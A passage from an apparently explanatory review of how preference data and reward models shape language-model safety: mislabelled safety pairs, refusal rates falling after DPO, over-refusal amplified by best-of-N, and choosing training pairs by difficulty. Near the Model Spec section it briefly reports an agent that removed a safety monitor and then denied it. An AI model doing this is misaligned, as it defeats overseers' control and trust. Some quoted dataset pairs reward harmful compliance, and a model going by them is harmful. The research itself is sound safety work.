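- Some thought that changing the subject was not enough and that the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user. The experts accepted a change of subject as safe.
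- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, because the question invited the user to continue. The experts called these responses safe too.

If annotators applied these policies to preference pairs, each policy would make the pairs hard to learn for a different reason. An annotator who judges the user's message has no consistent basis for choosing between two responses to it, so their labels may be close to random. An annotator who dislikes changes of subject would consistently prefer a direct refusal, and a model could learn that preference if enough other annotators shared it. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding. They would also make labels more consistent on the other two points, but the developer would first have to decide which policy to adopt.

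The method also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the user insists the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education called this unsafe, while those with less education called it safe. For most demographic groups, the method found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

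The individual examples are more convincing than the group comparisons. Each set of rules is fitted to only 350 conversations, so some differences between groups may be due to chance. The 123 annotators also evidently include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, which probably makes misunderstandings look more common than they were among careful annotators.

### Safety labels that do not mean "safe"

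To filter two of the most widely used safety datasets, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Across both datasets, only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

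The instructions to annotators explain most of this. PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels record which of two responses is safer, so when both help with a harmful request, the less harmful one is still labeled "chosen". HH-RLHF mostly compares responses for helpfulness, usually on ordinary requests. Both responses to these requests are likely to be harmless, and "rejected" only means less helpful.

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but their own figures contradict this. The judge found an unsafe chosen response in 82.2% of those pairs and a safe rejected response in 2.1%, which adds up to 84.3%. The filter removed only 84.0%, so about 0.3% of pairs must have had both problems. The same calculation for HH-RLHF gives the full breakdown, assuming that the judge's verdicts were the only filter:

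| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the last row have inverted safety labels. Most of the pairs the filter removed compare two unsafe responses or two safe ones. Their labels may be accurate answers to the question annotators received, which fits the 1.4% label error rate that Pan and colleagues estimated for PKU-SafeRLHF.

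If both responses in a pair are harmful, DPO trains the model to make one more probable relative to the other, and nothing in the pair shows that refusing would be better than either. A reward model trained to score less harmful responses higher might score harmless ones highest, but it would have to generalize beyond the responses in its training data. A pair can also directly discourage refusal. In one example from HH-RLHF, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected response declines to provide it, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?"

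The breakdown also affects how to run the disproportion test, because treating every pair in PKU-SafeRLHF as a safety pair would mostly measure how well models compare two harmful responses. That could be difficult even for a model that reliably prefers refusals, because it requires judging degrees of harm. Restricting the test to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response would leave only 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 10% of the HH-RLHF subset.

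All these percentages depend on one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one definition of safety. Kumar and colleagues checked the judge on 200 responses, half of which it had labelled safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the same responses without seeing its labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. Its labels matched theirs on 93% of the responses. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it had labelled safe.

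About 13% of the responses that the judge called safe in this check were unsafe according to the researchers. If the same error rate applied to the cleaned dataset, roughly one chosen response in eight would still be harmful. The true rate could be quite different, because the check used models' answers to harmful test prompts, not responses from the two datasets. The check still suggests that the judge probably did not overstate the share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF.

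A different judge could produce noticeably different figures. Three other models agreed with the researchers on 82% to 91% of the same responses. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the safety of responses about drugs and weapons, any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. Disagreement on that scale could not change the finding that most chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe, but it could easily double or halve the small share of pairs with inverted labels.

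### Pairs of similar refusals

Training with DPO can make a model less safe even when the safety labels are accurate. Razin and colleagues showed this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model decided whether each response was a refusal. The researchers always ranked a refusal above a response that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model on these pairs with DPO.

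The sole purpose of this training was to make the models refuse harmful requests, yet both refused much less often afterwards:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drop on held-out prompts was similar. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Because the two refusals in each pair were similar, training made the chosen refusals less probable (likelihood displacement), and much of the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request.

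To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score. At each position in a response, a language model computes a hidden embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and that the model uses to predict the next token. Let H(chosen) be the sum of these lists over all positions in the chosen response, and H(rejected) the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

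CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. The first term reflects how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen response's probability. The second reflects how much training on the chosen response raises its probability again. A higher score therefore predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

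Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose that H(chosen) is (3, 1). If H(rejected) is (4, 1), the two embeddings are similar and the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H(rejected) is (−1, 3), they are perpendicular and the score is 0 − 10 = −10. Training on the first pair is much more likely to make the chosen response less probable.

The score predicted this fall well on general chat data. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect, so a model can represent two responses similarly even when their wording is different.

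For the refusal data, the researchers corrected the score for length, because long rejected responses otherwise tend to score higher. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses mostly scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, was enough to lower refusal rates. When the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

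Counting unlearned pairs would not reveal this failure. The loss fell during training, so the models were learning to separate the chosen refusals from the rejected ones even as they became less safe. Same-type pairs are also common in existing data: about 82% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe responses. The danger may be smaller in that dataset, because Razin and colleagues' pairs came from the model being trained, which tends to produce two similar answers to the same prompt.

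The two models are small and date from 2024, but the underlying problem has persisted. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) notes that there was still no general way to keep chosen responses from losing probability across different training objectives, and tries to provide one.

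## How an unlearned judgment affects behaviour

A model can learn its training pairs and still become less safe, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows. It can also behave well even though it ranks many pairs in the wrong order. For a misordered pair to lead to harm, the same mistake has to carry over to answers the model writes itself, training or selection has to favour those answers, and every other safeguard has to fail to stop them. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, but no published study seems to have followed particular unlearned safety pairs through to harmful answers.

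### Better rankings, worse answers

Chen and colleagues tracked how ranking accuracy relates to the quality of a model's own answers during a single pass of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint they measured ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 judge the model's answers to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline in win rate.

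A second experiment multiplied c, the reference model's bias towards the rejected response, by a factor γ in the DPO loss, and trained models with nine values of γ. Setting γ to 0 removes the reference model's influence, and setting it to 2 doubles it. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when γ was large, which kept the model near its starting point, but not when γ was small.

Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability that a model acquires before preference training. Another possible explanation is that HH-RLHF is noisy, so some of the later gains in ranking accuracy may come from fitting wrong labels. Both explanations imply that a developer shouldn't insist on eliminating every unlearned pair. But the experiments used one small model and one dataset, and the win rate measures general quality, so a model's refusals could get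 better or worse without changing it much.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method shows how a rare scoring error can become a common one. Suppose that the reward model wrongly gives top scores to 2% of the answers, and that these errors are independent. The probability that at least one of them is among the N answers is

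1 − 0.98^N

| Answers per prompt | Chance that the winner is a wrongly scored answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 99% |

Only about 4% of random pairs would include one of these answers, so the errors could lower reward accuracy by at most about 4 points. Most misordered pairs do less damage than these errors, because a bad answer that outscores one other answer usually still scores below a third.

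Real errors probably aren't independent, since a reward model that overrates one harmful answer to a prompt is likely to overrate similar ones. If all the errors fall on a tenth of the prompts and affect 20% of the answers to them, best-of-16 picks a bad answer on 97% of those prompts and 10% of prompts overall. Compared with independent errors, clustered errors therefore lower the average failure rate but make failure almost certain on the affected prompts.

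How scores spread out matters as much as how often the reward model is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the method as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers vary more, accuracy improves at first and then declines as N grows. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

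N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) )

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. Two invented reward models show how sensitive this is. Both give correct answers an average of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the model orders 73% of pairs correctly and N* is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, the model still orders 71% correctly, but N* is only about 7.

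Yano and colleagues tested six well-regarded reward models on maths and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, often rose slowly, levelled off or fell, even though the chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising. They also devised a rule that uses only the scores to estimate the best number of answers to sample (N*), then stops there. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule raised accuracy in the cases where extra samples would have lowered it.

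Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for safety. The same pattern is plausible there, because harmful answers tend to vary much more than refusals, which would spread their scores more widely. The training data is also noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16 when 25% of labels were noisy, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

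Using several reward models together reduces such failures but doesn't eliminate them, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. One likely reason is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, as Wang and colleagues' ten reward models often did on HH-RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-N results much better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual knowledge and chat. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

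"RewardBench 2" reports using 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, because they had a different starting model from the language model or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. A reward model can therefore have many more unlearned pairs than another and still train an equally good language model.

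Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why some errors matter more than others. In the simplest case they analyse, reinforcement learning changes the model's raw score for a response in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the model's current average reward)

Overrating a response is usually harmless if its reward is still below average, because training keeps making that response less common. It also has little effect at first if the model almost never produces the response. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time and refuses otherwise, and a faulty reward model scores complying at 3 and refusing at 1. The average reward is 1.04. The push towards complying is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so it is 0.02 × 1.96, or about 0.04. If the model had complied 30% of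 the time, the push would have been 0.42, more than ten times as strong.

This protection is temporary, because training pushes harder toward compliance as compliance becomes more common. The penalty for diverging from the reference model, weighted by β, limits the increase. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of complying by e^(2/β), where 2 is the difference in reward. With β at 0.5, the compliance rate would rise from 2% to 53%. Without any training, best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model would return a harmful answer to 28% of such requests.

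Some reward errors even help training. When a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, training can stall on the mediocre response. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 as well, the model went straight to the best one. They saw a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, rewarding the model for each instruction it followed could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

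To test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training, researchers trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. They used ArmoRM as the standard of quality. They also tried versions of accuracy that ignore errors expected to be harmless under their theory. These usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the results concern general chat, and errors on safety prompts could follow a different pattern.

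The size of the gaps between a reward model's scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) showed that training is slow when a reward model gives a language model's answers nearly equal scores. A reward model could therefore rank every safety pair correctly and still be poor at training refusal if the gaps were tiny.

### What general preference data teaches

A model may also learn its training pairs well without learning to be safe, because the pairs don't teach the relevant behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this with three Pythia models and Llama-7B, which have between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses from about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained it on the comparisons with either PPO or DPO. The averages below cover all four models and both methods:

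| What they measured | Test | Average change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising that each of 983 described acts is wrong | 31% better | Both stages |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations, for about 1,200 provocative prompts | No clear change | Slight rise in fine-tuning, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse | Fine-tuning |
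| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 questions | 25% worse | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing personal details that the user had asked it to protect | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |

The percentages are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the share of wrong acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

The models may have improved on the ethics test simply by saying "yes" more often. They had to say whether an act was against human morality, and every act on the test was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. On the stereotype test, "yes" was always the bad answer, so saying it more often would make the results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the stereotype result arose because training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding morally acceptable acts to the ethics test would have shown whether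 the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

The training data explains the toxicity result. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic, so at most 8.6% of the pairs could contrast a highly toxic rejected response with a milder chosen one. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also taught the models to imitate the toxic ones, and later training on the comparisons only roughly cancelled this out.

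Li and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as general-purpose data, but it includes harmlessness comparisons, so their results don't show what happens when safety data is missing. The results fit better with Kumar and colleagues' finding that few HH-RLHF pairs contrast a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one.

Unlearned pairs can't explain most of the damage, because stereotyping and truthfulness got worse mainly during fine-tuning, before the models had seen any comparisons. Some of the pairs would also do harm if a model learned them. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity; the chosen response recommends malware, and the rejected one asks how the user plans to do it.

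Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, but they didn't test any. Their models are also years old and learned preferences from only this one source, unlike current commercial models.

### Safeguards other than preference pairs

An unlearned pair need not leave a dangerous request unguarded, because developers have other ways to make a model safe:

- Written principles tell the model, or another model that judges its answers, how to handle types of requests that no human has labelled.
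- Rule-based rewards add or subtract points for specific features of an answer, such as instructions for making a weapon.
- Safety reasoning has the model work through a written policy before it answers.
- Separate classifiers screen requests and answers, and block the ones they judge dangerous.

A rule-based reward can correct a misordered pair. If the reward model scores a harmful answer at 3 and a refusal at 1, a penalty of 5 lowers the harmful answer's score to −2 and restores the right order. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers works even if the language model's judgment stays wrong. Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, only 0.5% of the requests succeed. But both may fail on the same unusual requests. If the classifier catches only half of the model's dangerous answers, 2.5%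 succeed.

If a developer replaces human labels with a model's judgments based on written principles but still trains on preference pairs, the problems with DPO and shortcuts can remain.

OpenAI's recent work puts more emphasis on principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a new version of the company's guidance on how its models should behave, now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that more capable models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model that understood why a rule exists could, in principle, apply it to a request unlike any in its preference data.

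It is too early to say whether OpenAI's models can be trained to learn the five core values in its Model Spec. The company is exploring new training methods and will share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Constantin adds that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

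Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If this criticism is right, the examples may help least with borderline requests, where models need more help than they do in clear-cut cases.

It is unclear how much of commercial models' safety behaviour still comes from human preference pairs. The Model Spec doesn't show this, because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not the data that produces it. The effect of safety pairs that a model fails to learn is therefore most uncertain for the models in widest use.

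### Dangerous compliance, over-refusal and majority values

The other safeguards mainly address one kind of harm, compliance with dangerous requests. Even there, a low failure rate can be misleading because a user can try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%. This is like best-of-N sampling, except that the user rather than a reward model selects the answer. Developers can limit this by monitoring for repeated attempts, but a failure rate per request still understates the risk from a determined user.

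Over-refusal needs different remedies. A classifier that blocks answers can only add refusals, so it can't fix a model that already refuses too much. Best-of-N can make the problem worse. Suppose a model refuses a harmless but alarming request 5% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores refusals above good answers. At least one of 16 answers will be a refusal 56% of the time, so choosing the highest-scoring answer raises the refusal rate from 5% to 56%.

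Reinforcement learning may also get stuck on refusing borderline requests. A polite refusal is often a mediocre response to such a request, safer than careless compliance but worse than a careful, useful answer. Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests that training could settle on refusals if the model already refuses often and rarely writes the careful answer. This is an inference from their theory, which they didn't test on refusals.

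A language model's answers can always follow the majority's values even if the reward model makes no scoring errors. Suppose again that annotators split 70/30 between two kinds of answer, so a well-fitted reward model scores the majority's kind 0.85 higher. If the language model initially writes each kind half the time and scores vary little within each kind, best-of-4 sampling returns the majority's kind 94% of the time, and best-of-16 almost always does.

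Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With perfect training, the odds of the majority's answer become (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). If β is 1, the model gives that answer 70% of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, the share rises to more than 99.9%. The reward model's margin accurately reflects the 30% of annotators who disagree, but optimization nearly eliminates the answers they prefer.

A safety classifier won't catch this, because each answer is acceptable on its own and the unfairness appears only across many users. A written policy can help by letting users choose. *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that if OpenAI trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October update keeps most rules as defaults that users and developers can change.

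People with minority preferences can get the answers they want, but they have to ask. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. That rule guards against flattery, but if the default answers reflect the majority's preferences, people who share those preferences get what they want automatically, while everyone else has to know that they can ask.

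## Choosing training pairs by difficulty

Some of the pairs that a model fails to learn have bad labels, and forcing it to learn the others can make its answers worse. One remedy is data selection, which means using a score or a quota to choose which pairs to train on. Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. Several groups got better models by training on the easiest part of a dataset, while another reports good results from the hardest tenth. Nearly all judged success by general chat quality, so a method that does well in their tests could still remove pairs from which a model would learn when to refuse or what a minority values.

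### Training on the easiest pairs

After finding that difficult pairs lowered their models' win rates, Gao and colleagues developed a method called Selective DPO:

1. Compute every pair's validation loss, which requires six models trained on halves of the data.
2. Rank the pairs by this loss.
3. Go back to the original model and train it with DPO on only the pairs with the lowest loss, from easiest to hardest.

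For UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. WPO, a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights, was the strongest alternative on most of these measures:

| Training | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted |
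|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| WPO, all pairs | 23.7% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which judges often prefer. Adjusting for length reduces its gain over ordinary DPO from 16 points to 12 for Mistral and from 10 to 7 for Llama, so length explains only part of the gain. Training on easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so the order matters little.

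The comparison may somewhat favor Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from another group's paper, and they decided to keep half the data after seeing win rates on the same 805 questions, though with a different judge. The method also takes about 3.5 times as much computation as a single DPO run, because it trains six models and then a final one, each on half the data.

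Selecting by loss removes wrong labels along with hard judgments, so it cannot show which of the two was the problem. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate difficulty by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They defined an easy pair as one with a large gap between the two responses' scores. Easier pairs consistently improved results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, especially with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. But an oracle represents only one set of values, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs on which people sincerely disagree.

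### Why large reward gaps can help

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to prefer pairs with large margins. Noise in the labels makes a model underestimate how much better one response is than another. If the true margin for a type of pair is 2, the better response should win 88% of comparisons. If noise flips one label in five, the better response wins only 73%, and the best-fitting margin falls to about 1. Pairs with large measured margins are less likely to have flipped labels, so selecting them raises the model's estimates again.

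Their method, BeeS, combines margins from two sources, a separate reward model and a small DPO model trained on 2,000 of the pairs. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right. If these probabilities are p and q, the combined score is

pq / ( pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) )

Two probabilities of 0.7 give a score of 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. A pair that both sources moderately support therefore ranks above one on which they disagree.

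Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs chosen this way, about a tenth of the dataset, had a win rate of 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.3% when trained on the full dataset and 11.0% when trained on 6,000 random pairs. The benefit may shrink as models grow. Compared with training on the full dataset, selection raised the length-adjusted win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

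Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the Bradley-Terry model in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They show that the loss measured on a dataset estimates the expected loss more accurately when reward differences are large and consistent. Filtering data by this difference improved reward models built from three open models, and also improved the language models trained with those reward models.

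### Training on the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They computed the DPO reward margin of every pair in a dataset using a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through DPO, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

They argue that a pair with a margin near zero still gets a large weight in training, while a pair with a large margin gets almost none. This is true for the model that computed the margins, but the model trained on the selected pairs starts DPO with every margin at zero, so all pairs have equal weight at first. A large weight is also harmful if the pair's label is wrong.

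Qi and colleagues are unusual in reporting a safety score. They trained reward models from Gemma-2-2B on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which has separate scores for safety and reasoning:

| Dataset | Safety, selected 10% | Safety, random 10% | Safety, all pairs | Reasoning, selected 10% | Reasoning, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
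| Skywork | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.1% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 82.2% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

On every dataset, training on the selected pairs instead of the full data raised the safety score, by 1.4 to 4.3 points, and lowered the reasoning score, by 22 points on Skywork. An average over all subjects would hide both effects.

The safety gains are encouraging, but the scores partly reflect the starting model's earlier training. Reward models trained on SHP's Reddit votes scored around 80%, even though those votes are unlikely to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers also did not test whether the language models they trained on the selected pairs behaved more safely.

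Those language models had AlpacaEval 2 win rates 0.2 to 2.7 points higher when trained on the selected pairs than when trained on the full dataset. The full dataset was not hard to beat, since training on a random tenth of the data also did better on three of the four datasets. The selected pairs beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.0 points. With 805 questions and win rates near 18%, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points if every question counts as won or lost.

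Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but they ran it on 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too little restricts training to the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues describe Selective DPO as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues rank them by held-out loss.

### Close pairs and misordered pairs

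A "small" margin can mean one close to zero or one far below it. Qi and colleagues describe their selected pairs as boundary cases, on which the model is uncertain. But their algorithm ranks pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs that the model orders most wrongly come first. Three invented pairs show how much this matters:

| Margin | Loss | Rank by lowest loss | Rank by smallest signed margin | Rank by closeness to zero |
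|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking pairs by smallest signed margin reverses the order given by lowest loss. If the same model computed both, Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Selective DPO discards first. Pairs with a margin near zero fall in the middle of both rankings.

The hardest tenth of a typical dataset may well contain no close pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the labels on four of them, including UltraFeedback. If the model that Qi and colleagues used for selection disagrees with a similar share of labels, it misorders every pair in the lowest tenth.

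Deng and colleagues tested the two kinds of pair separately. They selected 2,000 pairs with the largest positive margins, 2,000 with margins nearest zero and 2,000 with the most negative margins, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers on three tasks:

| Pairs used for training | Summaries of Reddit posts | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
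| Reward model's margin: largest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model's margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model's margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| DPO margin: largest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| DPO margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| DPO margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

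Close pairs were somewhat less useful than random ones, and pairs with strongly negative margins were much worse, usually disastrous. Pairs with large positive margins were usually good, but on the Reddit summaries, those with large DPO margins were worse than a random sample, so relying on a single score can be badly misleading.

During training, the loss on the most negative pairs fell as quickly as the loss on the most positive ones, while the loss on close pairs levelled off much higher. A model can thus easily learn the negative pairs when it trains only on them, but in a mixed dataset they remain unlearned because most other pairs train the model toward the opposite preference. Close pairs are hard to learn even alone, as one would expect if their labels are nearly random.

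These results are hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' gains on UltraFeedback. They used a different model for selection, trained larger models and kept about three times as many pairs, any of which could matter. One of their results fits better with Deng and colleagues' findings. On SHP, training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins gave an overall RewardBench score of 70.6%, but training on the lowest 5% gave only 62.8%, and the safety score dropped from 80.6% to 61.8%. The drop is probably not due to a lack of data, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the gains on UltraFeedback came from only about 6,000. More plausibly, many of the pairs with the very lowest margins are mislabelled.

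The source of the margin matters as well as its size. Deng and colleagues found that DPO margins from 1B and 3B models were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with a separate reward model's margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, note that the two types of margin often conflict on the same data. They propose choosing pairs by the gap between them, which favours pairs where the reward model scores one response clearly higher but the model being trained has not yet learned the preference. This is a sensible way to look for useful hard pairs if the reward model is right.

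Difficulty scores can be misleading for classifiers too. Du and colleagues found that the examples selected depended more on the underlying measurement, such as training loss or the model's internal representation, than on the selection algorithm. Some methods meant to find difficult examples picked ones that the model classified correctly and confidently. No method was best in every case, and selecting for difficulty worked well mainly when the researchers kept a large share of the data.

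### Difficult prompts

A prompt can also be difficult regardless of which two responses are paired with it. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models write ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign of a difficult prompt. They made each training pair from the best and worst of five answers written by the model being trained.

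They compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with equally large random samples of the rest:

| Model | Length-adjusted win rate, hardest quarter | Length-adjusted win rate, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Difficult prompts were less useful than easier ones for the two weaker models but about equally useful for the strongest one. Tulu and Llama both have 8 billion parameters, so a model's existing capability apparently matters here, not only its size. Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's length-adjusted win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%.

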